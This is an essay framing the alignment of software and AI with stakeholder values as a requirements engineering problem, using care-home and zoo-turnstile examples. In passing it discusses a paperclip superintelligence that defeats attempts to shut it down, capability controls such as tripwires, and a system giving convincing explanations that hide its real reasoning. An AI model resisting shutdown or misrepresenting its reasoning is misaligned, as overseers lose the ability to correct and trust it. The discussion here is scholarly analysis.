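# Aligning Software with Stakeholder Values as a Requirements Engineering Problem

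## Requirements, stakeholders and human values

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with finding out what people need from a system and stating those needs precisely enough for developers to build and check it. These people are the system's stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses it, pays for it, builds it or is affected by it. A hospital's patients are stakeholders in its scheduling software even if only the clerks log in. Besides practical needs, stakeholders have values, such as privacy, fairness or independence, which software can serve or damage. A system is aligned with its stakeholders' values when, in its real setting, it meets requirements that adequately express those values. On this view, alignment is the responsibility of requirements engineers, who already know the related problem of systems that match their documentation but still disappoint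 the people who wanted them.

### What requirements engineers do

Requirements engineering usually begins with elicitation, in which engineers identify the people the system will affect, then interview them, watch them work, or show them prototypes and storyboards to see what they object to. In modelling, engineers record what they have learned in diagrams and other notations, which are informal at first so that stakeholders without technical training can correct them, and stricter later. *Research Directions in Requirements Engineering* (Cheng and Atlee, 2007) describes analysis as a search for errors in these models: ambiguity, inconsistency, obstacles to a requirement, and missing assumptions. The engineers then write a specification, a single detailed description that programmers can work from.

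Engineers then make two checks that are easy to confuse. Validation is the check that the documents express what stakeholders actually need. It depends partly on judgement and normally requires the stakeholders to take part. Verification is the check that the specification meets the requirements as written, which engineers can sometimes prove if those requirements are in a formal language. Only validation has a chance of revealing a value that nobody elicited, because verification takes the written requirements as given. Because needs change, engineers also manage requirements over the system's life. They record links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that depend on it, a practice called traceability, and use these links to estimate what a change will cost.

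Cheng and Atlee argue that requirements engineering is difficult because it deals with the problem, while most of software engineering deals with a solution. Engineers start from vague and often conflicting ideas of what the problem is. The documents they write must make sense to people who know nothing about computing but be exact enough for developers.

Engineers have to distinguish requirements from specifications. Requirements are conditions that stakeholders want to hold in the world once the system is in use, and a specification describes what the system itself must do. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the difference with software that controls a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer's requirements are that nobody enters without paying and that anyone who has paid can enter. But the software cannot detect that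 a person has entered the zoo. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. The specification can refer only to these events. Roughly, it would have the software keep the barrier locked until there have been more coins than pushes, and then unlock it.

What connects the specification to the requirements is a set of domain assumptions, things that engineers take to be true of the surroundings whatever the software does. Here they include the assumption that a visitor cannot get in without pushing the barrier, and that a locked barrier does not move. Jackson and Zave put the contrast in grammatical terms: requirements are in the optative mood, the mood of wishes, and assumptions are in the indicative, the mood of facts. Suppose that a visitor vaults over the barrier. The software has then done everything in its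 specification, and the requirement fails all the same, because an assumption was false. (Engineers can also write this dependence as a logical formula.)

Even in an example this small, the choice of stakeholders matters. The customer did not ask for payments and entries to alternate, because that would inconvenience teachers who arrive with a class of children. Jackson and Zave also ask whether the requirement is really about a turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about the zoo's profits, and somebody has to decide which of these levels to work at.

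### Goals, qualities and softgoals

Engineers commonly divide requirements into two kinds. A functional requirement concerns what the system does, such as releasing the barrier after payment. A quality requirement, which many writers call non-functional, concerns how well the system does it, such as how quickly the barrier releases or how well it resists tampering.

Engineers connect such requirements with the purposes behind them by drawing goal models, diagrams that break high-level goals into subgoals and tasks and show who or what is responsible for each. One widely studied notation, i* (pronounced "i star"), dates from the mid-1990s, and *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) sets out a common core for it. Each actor, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of software, has a boundary, and the analyst places what that actor wants inside it. A goal is a state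 of affairs with clear-cut criteria of achievement, while a quality is an attribute of which the actor wants some level. The remaining elements are tasks, which are actions, and resources, which tasks consume or consult.

Refinement links connect a parent goal to its children. An AND-refinement means that the parent needs all of its children, and an OR-refinement means that it needs at least one. In the guide's running example, a student planning a university trip can book the parts separately, buy a bundle, or do both. To choose between such options, the analyst adds contribution links from each option to the qualities it affects. "Make" and "break" links represent sufficient evidence for or against a quality being satisfied, while "help" and "hurt" links represent weaker evidence. If the student also wants to avoid paying out of pocket, an analyst might draw a "hurt" link to that quality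 from any option that requires a deposit.

Earlier versions of i* distinguished goals from softgoals, which have no sharp test of success and can be met only to a degree. Dalpiaz and colleagues dropped the distinction because modellers applied it inconsistently, and their "quality" can be either precise or vague. The term "softgoal" is still useful for discussing values. A patient's dignity, for example, has no threshold at which it is fully satisfied, so there can only be more or less evidence that a design respects it.

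### What counts as a value

Software researchers most often borrow their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. They are beliefs tied to feeling, and people use them to judge actions, policies and one another. How a person ranks them is part of what makes that person distinctive. People are seldom aware of applying their values, though. According to Schwartz (2022), they become aware of them when an action has conflicting implications for values they cherish, which suggests that engineers may not learn much by asking people directly about their values.

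Values differ from preferences and norms. A preference concerns a particular thing, such as dark screens, while a value applies across situations. Someone who values independence will look for it at work, at home and in an app's settings. A norm is a rule about what people may or may not do. IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, describes norms in its glossary entry *norms* as "ought to" statements that support underlying values. For example, "Do not read other people's messages" is a norm that supports the value of privacy. Norms therefore fall between general values and specific requirements.

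Human values also differ from economic value, though the shared word has caused some confusion. An older line of research called "value-based software engineering" is chiefly about what software is worth in money, and programmers who talk of "delivering value" generally mean business value. Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues (2019) also separate values from ethics in *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering*. Schwartz's scheme involves no moral judgement, so wealth counts as a value just as social justice does. An accurate record of stakeholders' values therefore does not determine whether a system ought to serve those values.

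### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derives ten basic values from three universal conditions of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arranges the values in a circle, and the rows below follow that order, so the last row is adjacent to the first.

| Value | Central goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
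| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
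| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Conformity and tradition share a wedge because both involve subordinating oneself to outside expectations. The closer two values lie, the more similar the motives behind them. Achievement is next to power because personal success tends to raise a person's standing over others. Values on opposite sides conflict. Someone intent on personal success is likely to neglect people who need help, and pursuing novelty tends to erode old customs. Openness to change therefore opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Schwartz observes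 that people cope with these tensions by pursuing competing values in different acts, at different times and in different settings. A software designer has less flexibility, since a default setting is one choice that applies to many users on many occasions.

The evidence is stronger for the circular structure of Schwartz's theory than for the completeness of its list of ten values. Schwartz reports support for the structure in samples from 67 nations, and later work extended the tests to 82 countries. People rank the values differently, but the same pattern of compatibility and opposition recurs. To look for gaps in the list, local researchers in 18 countries added survey items on values they thought might be missing. Responses to the new items followed the same pattern as responses to the existing ones, and no eleventh value emerged. Schwartz accepts that no test of this kind can be definitive.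 The number ten is also partly a matter of convenience, because the circle is a continuum that researchers can divide more finely. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality research, presents a version of the theory with 19 values.

The same review found that Schwartz's model of values was the most common, used in 34 articles against 10 for moral foundations, a rival framework. Other inventories include Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey of 36 values, half of them life goals and half ways of behaving, and a list of 16 values that An-Shou Cheng and Kenneth Fleischmann produced in 2010 by merging 12 earlier inventories. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) concludes that researchers do not all agree on how many human values there are or how to model them.

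*A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019) had seven raters classify research papers by Schwartz's values. Schwartz's scheme places privacy under self-direction, but the raters commonly put it under security. This is probably partly because "security" in computing means protection against attack, which is much narrower than Schwartz's safety and stability. The two classifications also suggest different designs. An engineer who thinks of privacy as security will use encryption, while one who thinks of it as self-direction will want to give people a say in what the system collects about them. A list of values is therefore much more useful for starting a conversation with stakeholders than for classifying their concerns.

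### Why a quality attribute is not a value

The best-known standard list of desirable software properties is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, which covers quality attributes such as security, safety and usability. *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) argues that such properties are means of supporting values, so a system that scores well on them has not necessarily taken care of the values themselves. For example, security supports the value of privacy, and safety supports the value of health. A specification that contains only the properties may leave out the reason for wanting them.

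A system can pass its quality tests and still fail its stakeholders. Herrmann and colleagues describe a development team that simplifies an interface to make it more accessible. Usability improves, but if the simplification removes information that users with specific needs depend on, it excludes those users. Similarly, a database could resist every attack its testers can devise and still give its users no privacy because its owner sells the contents to advertisers. In goal-model terms, a quality attribute usually "helps" a value (contributes to it) but seldom "makes" it (satisfies it on its own).

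Whittle and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that functional requirements capture the "what" of a system, non-functional requirements the "how", and values the "why". If engineers write the "why" beside each requirement, a later team can at least see what a feature was for before changing it. Usage is not uniform. The same article calls security and performance "technical values" and elsewhere counts privacy among quality concerns.

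### From value sensitive design to software engineering

Systematic work on values in computing began before software engineers took an interest in it. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing value sensitive design around 1990, within research on information systems and human-computer interaction. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe it as a way to account for human values throughout the design process, using three kinds of investigation that designers repeat and combine.

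Conceptual investigations consist largely of reasoning about who is affected, which values are at stake, and how designers should trade one value against another. Empirical investigations use social science methods to study how the people affected understand and experience the technology. The Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* explains that in technical investigations, designers either assess how well existing mechanisms support a given value or develop new ones that support it better. An early case concerned informed consent to browser cookies, the small files by which websites recognise returning visitors. Conceptual analysis broke informed consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. Designers could then compare what browsers did against these components, and the work led to consent tools for the Mozilla browser.

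Value sensitive design traditionally defined a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. The ethicist Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that so loose a definition lets designers confuse stakeholders' preferences with moral values. Friedman and David Hendry have since said that the approach is committed to at least human well-being, justice and dignity. In software engineering, Whittle and colleagues found the methods hard to apply to technical work because nobody had extended them to design patterns, code and tests.

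Around 2018 a group at Monash University in Australia set out to fill that gap. *Operationalizing human values in software* (2018), a research roadmap by Davoud Mougouei, Jon Whittle and others, identifies three obstacles: values are hard to define in terms engineers can put into practice, they are mostly ignored in design decisions, and they are hard to measure. It proposes work on practical definitions, design and measurement. Perera and colleagues, from the same group, then examined how much software engineering research dealt with values. Of 1,350 papers from four leading conferences and journals between 2015 and 2018, they judged 16% directly relevant to human values. For 60% of the values in Schwartz's scheme, they found no relevant paper. These figures may somewhat understate the field's interest, because a paper counted only if its main contribution was about defining, refining, measuring,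 delivering or validating a value, and the raters worked from titles, abstracts and keywords.

In 2019, Whittle and colleagues asked software engineers to treat human values as "first class entities", with the same standing as security and performance. They pointed to Volkswagen, whose emissions software contradicted the company's stated value of "responsible thinking", and to automated pricing that raised air fares for people fleeing Hurricane Irma, apparently without anyone intending it. They also reported on projects with not-for-profit organisations. Each project produced a working system in nine months, and the researchers concluded that engineers could handle values by adapting existing methods rather than inventing new ones. That conclusion needs some caution because the projects were exploratory and the researchers had chosen partners who already had clear ideas about their values.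 They acknowledge that commercial software still needed separate study. Shahin and colleagues counted 51 published proposals for handling values in software up to 2020.

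## Value alignment stated as a requirements problem

The software at the zoo gate keeps out people who have not paid only because certain things are true of visitors and barriers. In a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson wrote this dependence as a formula:

D, S ⊨ R

R stands for the requirements, S for the specification and D for the domain assumptions (some authors write K instead of D). The comma means "together with", and ⊨ means "entails". So the requirements hold in every situation where the assumptions are true and the machine behaves as specified. D and S must also be consistent with each other, because a contradiction entails everything, including any requirement.

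Zave describes the framework as a way to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering. Alignment research would benefit from a similar criterion. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles on value alignment and found that definitions of the term were diverse and often shallow, and that some articles gave none. Some researchers take alignment to mean coordinating objective functions, while others take it to mean a preference among norms.

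In Zave and Jackson's terms, a system is aligned when the domain assumptions D are true, the machine does what the specification S describes, D and S entail the requirements R, and R adequately expresses the stakeholders' values. The formula has no symbol for those values. A value such as privacy is not a statement that is true or false of a situation, so nobody can prove that R follows from it. People have to judge whether R is adequate before they can apply the formula.

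### Three ways to fail

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a password system that might work well in an office but fail in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. Suppose that the doors lead to the residents' own rooms and that the value at stake is privacy, in the sense of a say over who comes in. The engineers might write:

- R: Nobody enters a resident's room without that resident's permission.
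- S: The lock opens when someone types the room's code, and locks again when the door closes.
- D: A locked door keeps people out. People go in one at a time and shut the door behind them. Only people with the resident's permission know the code.

If the assumptions in D are true and the lock behaves as specified, R follows. But residents who forget their codes may keep a shared list beside the lift, where anyone can read it. The lock then still meets its specification, but strangers walk in because an assumption in D was false.

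The specification can also be too weak. If the engineers leave relocking out of S, the room stays unlocked for the rest of the day after the first carer types the code. Every assumption is true and the lock meets S, but S does not guarantee R.

The most serious failure for values is in R itself. The engineers might have interviewed the manager but none of the residents, and written that nobody may enter without the *management's* permission. A lock can enforce this rule perfectly, with every document and test result in order, and still let a cleaner on the management's list walk in on a resident who is getting dressed.

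Engineers need different checks to catch these failures. An attempt to verify the design by proof would expose the missing words about locking, but not the list by the lift or the residents nobody asked. Finding those is a matter for validation, which for Easterbrook covers the facts about the domain as well as the requirements. (A lock that opens on the wrong code has an ordinary programming fault, which the formula does not cover. Such faults are much harder to rule out in machine-learned components.)

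The same failure can be diagnosed as a wrong requirement or a false assumption, depending on how the requirement is written. In an example from van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a controller releases a car's handbrake when the motor speed rises, which also happens when the air conditioner starts. If the requirement is that the brake releases whenever the motor speeds up, a car that rolls away when the air conditioner starts has met its requirement, and the requirement was wrong. If the requirement is that the brake releases only when the driver wants to start, the same accident comes from the false assumption that the motor speeds up only then. Writing requirements closer to what people care about makes R a better expression of the value but also makes it depend on more assumptions.

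Van Lamsweerde points out that engineers can negotiate or weaken a requirement but not a fact. Expectations about how people will behave fall in between. The machine cannot enforce them, and they may need procedures for people to follow. The assumption that residents keep their codes to themselves is one such expectation. The home can support it with reminders, or the engineers can stop relying on it and give residents key fobs.

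### When satisfaction is only provisional

Entailment is a demanding standard. If D and S entail R, they still entail it whatever else is true, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. The care home's engineers could meet that standard only if D excluded fires, power cuts, burglars and everything else that might interfere, and nobody can list all of these.

Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner (2008), in *Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering*, also objected that Zave and Jackson's categories leave out much of what stakeholders tell engineers. The later journal version, *A core ontology for requirements*, lists four basic concerns: beliefs, desires, intentions and evaluations. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, give the resulting formula in a simplified notation:

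K, P |~ G, Q, A

Engineers start with everything except P, which they have to find.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the care home |
|---|---|---|
| K | Domain assumptions | Residents keep their codes to themselves |
| P | Plans | Fit code locks, and have staff knock first |
| G | Goals | Nobody enters without the resident's permission |
| Q | Quality constraints and softgoals | The lock responds within two seconds; residents feel at home |
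| A | Attitudes, including preferences | Residents would sooner wait for help than have staff walk in |

The sign |~ stands for defeasible consequence. K and P give good reason to expect that the plan will satisfy the stakeholders, but new information can overturn the conclusion even if no one made a logical mistake. For example, if a resident collapses behind a locked door, the plan no longer serves that resident. Kaindl and Ferdigg consider this more realistic than entailment, though it gives less assurance. A claim of alignment in this sense is relative to what people know so far, and the engineer has to reconsider it when they learn something new.

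Attitudes express how much stakeholders favour or disfavour the other elements. Zave and Jackson treated every requirement as compulsory. With attitudes, some requirements become optional, and preferences rank elements of the same type, so engineers can look for the best plan as well as an acceptable one. In *Techne*, Jureta, Borgida and colleagues used these ideas to build a modelling language for comparing alternative designs by how desirable stakeholders find them. Attitudes suit values because people rank their values. They also let engineers describe a plan that achieves every compulsory goal but sacrifices the optional ones people cared about most, a failure that D, S ⊨ R cannot represent.

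Preferences also carry over from softgoals to the quality constraints that approximate them. If residents rank feeling at home above quick service, the measurable stand-ins for those softgoals keep the same order. Kaindl and Ferdigg object that Jureta's formulation takes both softgoals and quality constraints as given, although deriving the constraints from the softgoals is a key part of the engineers' work. This objection is serious for values, because stakeholders may say they want to feel at home but seldom have a measure of it. The formula also does not combine the attitudes of people who disagree, such as residents who rank privacy first and night staff who rank safety first.

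### Superintelligence as a requirements problem

Kaindl and Ferdigg restated the formula to find out whether requirements theory could cover superintelligence, meaning an AI system with abilities far beyond those of humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the whole world into paperclips and defeats anyone who tries to switch it off. Writers on AI safety compare such cases to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Kaindl and Ferdigg see these cases as requirements stated too loosely, and they found no earlier work on AI safety that described the problem this way.

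Kaindl and Ferdigg distinguish two tasks. One is to specify requirements to a superintelligence that already exists, as a customer would to a contractor. Natural language is ambiguous, so "Can you produce paperclips?" could be a question or a request. Formal logic would reduce the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to establish what counts as a paperclip in the real world, and that leaves loopholes. Requirements engineers also have no general solution to incomplete requirements. Kaindl and Ferdigg tentatively conclude that perfect specification may be impossible, and add that a perfect specification would not help against a malevolent system that disregarded what people told it.

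The other task is to do requirements engineering on the superintelligence itself while people are still building it. Kaindl and Ferdigg draw on two groups of control methods that Bostrom described. Capability control limits what the system can do by confining it to approved channels, surrounding it with incentives, restricting its cognitive capacities, or installing tripwires that shut it down. They think engineers could write most of these as ordinary constraints, using existing theory. Motivation selection shapes what the system pursues by giving it explicit rules, limiting the scope of its ambitions, setting up an indirect procedure for arriving at its values, or starting with a system whose motives are already benevolent and making it more intelligent. They argue that this second group goes beyond what requirements theory covers.

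Their reason is that the goals in G belong to stakeholders. Tropos, a method for building software agents, assigns goals to the agents, but designers derive them from the stakeholders' goals and fix them in advance. If the designers do this correctly, the two sets of goals agree. Jureta and others later extended the theory to adaptive systems, which switch configurations when they detect that they are missing their requirements, but each configuration still has to satisfy what stakeholders asked for. Kaindl and Ferdigg assume that a superintelligence would form new goals while running. The formula has no place for such goals, because they are not facts that hold whatever the system does, no stakeholder asked for them, and no designer planned them. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a new formulation that would include these goals and their alignment with the stakeholders' goals, but do not supply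 one.

This omission matters little for a conventional machine, because S describes behaviour at the interface and a machine that meets S is satisfactory whatever goes on inside it. The omission becomes serious when S is little more than a goal, such as "make paperclips", and the system has to work out the behaviour itself. Engineers then have no detailed description to compare its planned behaviour with, so they need some assurance about the subgoals it will adopt. This applies to any system with enough freedom to set its own subgoals, including systems far short of superintelligence.

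A follow-up, Kaindl and Ferdigg's *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (2020), adds that a superintelligence could create hazards even if none of its functions failed, whereas safety standards such as ISO 26262, for cars, concentrate on functions that fail. The contrast is fair, but requirements engineers are already familiar with problems that involve no malfunction, such as the visitor who vaults the zoo barrier and the list of codes by the lift. Kaindl and Ferdigg were also preparing web questionnaires for people of different ages, occupations and levels of education. They planned to turn the answers into a draft requirements specification, send it back to the respondents, and revise it. Nobody had yet tried the method, but it would at least ask people other than AI researchers what they want from such a system.

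### The Specification Trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that "content-based" methods cannot by themselves produce robust alignment, in which a system keeps the same commitments as it gains abilities, meets unfamiliar situations and acquires new tools. Developers using these methods make a system optimise towards a formal object that represents human values, such as a reward function, a utility function or a list of written principles. A set of requirements becomes such an object once developers make a system optimise towards it. The argument has three premises.

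David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. When a person prefers answer A to answer B, the choice may express a moral conviction, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the system. More data about people's choices cannot show which choices they ought to make. Developers might respond by assuming that people have a utility function and using the data only to estimate it. Spizzirri argues that this assumption is itself a value judgement, even though it is presented as a modelling choice.

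This premise is sound, and it applies to requirements engineers too. Interviews with the residents cannot establish that the home ought to respect their wishes. But the engineers don't need to derive that from the interviews, because someone with the authority to decide can adopt a wish as a requirement. The premise implies that somebody has to make a value judgement and answer for it, but not that specification must fail.

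Another premise is Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, which holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If Berlin is right, developers who write one have to weight the values arbitrarily, rank outcomes inconsistently from one context to another, or leave some values out. They could instead keep every option that no other option beats on all counts, and leave those options unranked. Spizzirri replies that a system must still choose one option when it acts, so it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or a human decision every time, which is impractical at scale. A content moderation system, for example, has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and any set of weights sacrifices something important.

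The trouble with this reply is that it applies to every agent. A human moderator also has to keep the post or delete it, and so does a system whose values emerged through interaction, the kind of alternative Spizzirri favours. If pluralism means that acting always involves loss, the loss comes from acting rather than from writing a specification. A specification at least records the choice, so other people can dispute it.

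The remaining premise is what Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem. The original frame problem was how a reasoning system could determine what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In the extended version, any fixed encoding of values will fit poorly in situations that the system's own operation creates. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect its internal processing. "Transparency" now has two meanings, which the original encoding cannot separate because the distinction did not exist when the developers wrote it. Retraining on human ratings would not help if the raters cannot tell the difference either. Consent may also take on two meanings when users approve actions only because the system has cultivated their trust.

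This is the strongest of the premises, and requirements engineers have long accepted a version of it. A system in use changes the facts in D and can change what the words in R mean. Easterbrook wrote in 2004 that delivering a system inevitably changes the problem, so engineers should never treat a problem statement as fixed. Spizzirri considers continual updating and calls it a moving trap, because every new version is still a formal object with the same weaknesses. That is true, but a specification that people keep correcting can still be good enough at each stage, provided they find its faults before the harm is too great.

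Spizzirri's argument depends most on how the three problems combine. Developers can learn values from data only if the data converge, which pluralism prevents. They can weight conflicting values only if they have grounds for the weights, which facts cannot provide. They can encode either result only if the concepts involved stay stable. Each solution therefore depends on the others, and Spizzirri argues that appeals to moral realism or to higher-level preferences about resolving conflicts only move the difficulty elsewhere. But this circularity is inescapable only if each solution has to be complete. The care home can decide by vote that privacy outweighs quick cleaning, see what goes wrong, and change the rule, without solving any of the three problems in general.

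Spizzirri comes close to granting this. The paper describes its result as a ceiling on content-based methods, which remain useful below it, and allows that partial, repeated specification of processes and constraints "may work in practice". It therefore gives good reason to think that nobody can write R once, in full, and leave a powerful system to pursue it indefinitely, but much less reason to abandon specification in favour of values that emerge through a system's development. Spizzirri concedes that such values might diverge from human ones and would be at least as hard to verify. The paper offers only argument for its claim that these risks are easier to manage, and leaves the experiments to later papers.

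Spizzirri also denies that good behaviour amounts to alignment. A lookup table that returns "2" for "1+1" matches a calculator without doing any arithmetic. Likewise, a system trained to earn high scores may imitate concern for values until conditions change. Requirements engineers define alignment by what happens in the world, so they need not accept this philosophical claim. But they should accept its practical implication that good results under familiar conditions are weak evidence that a machine will meet its specification under unfamiliar ones.

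### Gaps that outside norms can fill

Economists and legal scholars have also spent decades studying instructions that nobody can make complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare giving an AI system its objective with hiring a person under a contract. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. This is routinely impossible in practice because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a contract to "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards in AI as equally routine.

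Their main example is a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase of water appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because the contract also has implied terms that come from law and custom. A worker who broke the vase could lose wages, be fired, get a bad reputation or simply feel ashamed.

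A rule against breaking vases would not be enough for the robot. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict whether the community would judge an action wrongful in the situation at hand, and weigh that against taking the action. They consider building a particular community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract.

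This fits the defeasible relation of Jureta and colleagues well. Engineers can conclude that carrying boxes by the shortest route satisfies the stakeholders until they add a vase to K, and outside norms explain why they should then withdraw that conclusion. The account also offers an answer to the extended frame problem, since courts and customs regularly extend old rules to new cases.

It does less to answer the other two premises of the Specification Trap. A community's punishments are facts about that community, and communities have punished people for things they should have tolerated. When communities disagree about the vase, the system needs to know whose judgement to predict. It must also give that judgement some weight. Workers can lose wages and reputation, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such penalties are difficult to transfer to a machine. They suggest building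 in something like an internal sense of disapproval. They call the need for outside norms a conjecture and support it with analogy and theory, not tests on a working system.

Contract theory also suggests that adding measurable requirements to close the gaps can draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be better to weaken or remove the reward for the measurable task. In the care home, a strict target for response times could discourage staff from knocking and waiting for an answer, even if every document says that privacy comes first.

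### Aligned for whom, and at what cost

A central question in LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) is whose judgement counts. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. LaCroix argues that when the agent is an AI system, misalignment can arise along three axes. The system's formal objective may be a poor proxy for the real one. The people who delegate may lack the information to predict or check what the system does. And there are usually many principals with conflicting interests, including people the system affects.

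Predictive policing illustrates all three. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime. Since nobody can observe future crime, the models learn from arrest records, which largely show where police have been active. More patrols in those places produce more arrests, which appear to confirm the prediction. The communities that bear the consequences have the least access to the model and the least power to correct it. A police department might find the system satisfactory while these communities find it harmful, so calling the system aligned makes little sense without saying for whom. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides, and concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. Institutions have to decide which objectives are acceptable, make systems open to inspection, and give affected people a way to contest decisions.

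According to LaCroix, alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow target and few direct stakeholders. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem. It is consistent with the earlier formulas because more settings mean more assumptions in D, and more stakeholders mean more versions of R.

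Requirements engineers can answer much of LaCroix's question. They can address "for whom" by writing a separate R for each group of stakeholders and checking which of these requirements D and S secure. They can address "enough" by testing a system against a threshold, once somebody has set one. They can also report part of the cost by using traceability links and goal models to show which requirements a design gives up and whose they were.

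LaCroix is more pessimistic about measurement, and argues that for sufficiently complex objectives nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle. Anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective could use that measurement to build a better proxy. This may rule out a single overall score, but people can still recognise particular failures, as LaCroix does in discussing policing. For example, a resident who has no way to measure privacy can still tell that the cleaner should not have walked in.

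Engineers cannot settle who has the authority to choose between the versions of R. Some philosophers propose that stakeholders who disagree about values could still agree on a fair way to decide. LaCroix accepts that this could reduce conflict over authority, but notes that powerful and well-informed people would still have more influence, and that objectives could still be poor proxies and systems hard to inspect. The governance argument is limited for the same reason. Even a fully legitimate body that adopts a requirement needs a specification that secures it and assumptions that are true, and finding these is engineering work. The care home's engineers can report that a design meets the manager's requirement but not the residents', and what it would take to satisfy both. The home, its residents and its regulators must decide whether the manager's authority over the building outweighs a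 resident's say over a bedroom.

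## Intended, embodied and realised values

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, distinguishes between intended values, which designers aim at, embodied values, which a design serves when people use it properly, and realised values, which result from actual use. For example, a care home may promise its residents privacy and order locks to protect it, but strangers may still walk into their rooms. To fix this, the home has to find out whether the engineers designed the locks badly or whether people did not use them as intended.

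### What it takes to embody a value

Kroes and van de Poel gave the original account of embodied values for technical artefacts in *Can technology embody values?* (2014), and van de Poel extended it to AI systems in 2020. On this account, an artefact embodies a value if and only if people designed it for that value and, because they did, using it is conducive to the value in appropriate circumstances.

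Engineers design sea dikes to protect people from floods, and dikes do protect them, so a dike embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it for killing, so it does not embody that disvalue. It does not embody health either, although cutting bread may help keep someone alive. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller quotes the explanation that a knife's function is clearly separate from any value it may eventually serve, whereas a dike's function, protection from flooding, is hardly distinguishable from safety.

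Intentions alone or outcomes alone are a poor basis for judging a system. The designers of a faulty pacemaker may have cared a great deal about patients' well-being, but the device still fails patients. Outcomes are not known until the system is in use, and they may have little to do with its design. One fatal accident does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, because freak conditions or misuse may have caused it. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reasons problem. Someone who has promised to look after a friend's bicycle has a reason to protect it, but the reason comes from the promise rather than from anything about the bicycle.

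In Zave and Jackson's terms, a design embodies a value roughly when S secures R as long as people use the system as D assumes. But the formula leaves out the condition about the designers' purpose. Suppose engineers fitted the care home's locks only to prevent theft, and the locks also happened to protect privacy. R would hold, but the locks would not embody privacy, and a later team might remove the protection without knowing that anyone relied on it.

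By the same condition, a recommender system that steadily pushes people into echo chambers does not embody untruth or disrespect if its designers wanted only to serve customers. Van de Poel admits that this may seem mistaken, but dropping the condition would mean that bread knives embody killing. The proposed answer is that designers acquire a duty to redesign once harm occurs systematically, and that until they do, the system fails to embody the opposite, positive value. This answer reasonably identifies what needs repair, but it is too lenient on designers who never check for harm.

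Outsiders also struggle to find out what designers intended, and members of a large team may have intended different things. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, who thinks that technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad, challenges opponents to point to the value in a bridge's blueprint. Miller replies with a test under which an artefact embodies a value if a function is laden with that value, the artefact needs certain features to perform the function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The test applies to physical features, but investigators could also apply it to software.

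### Repairing a gap

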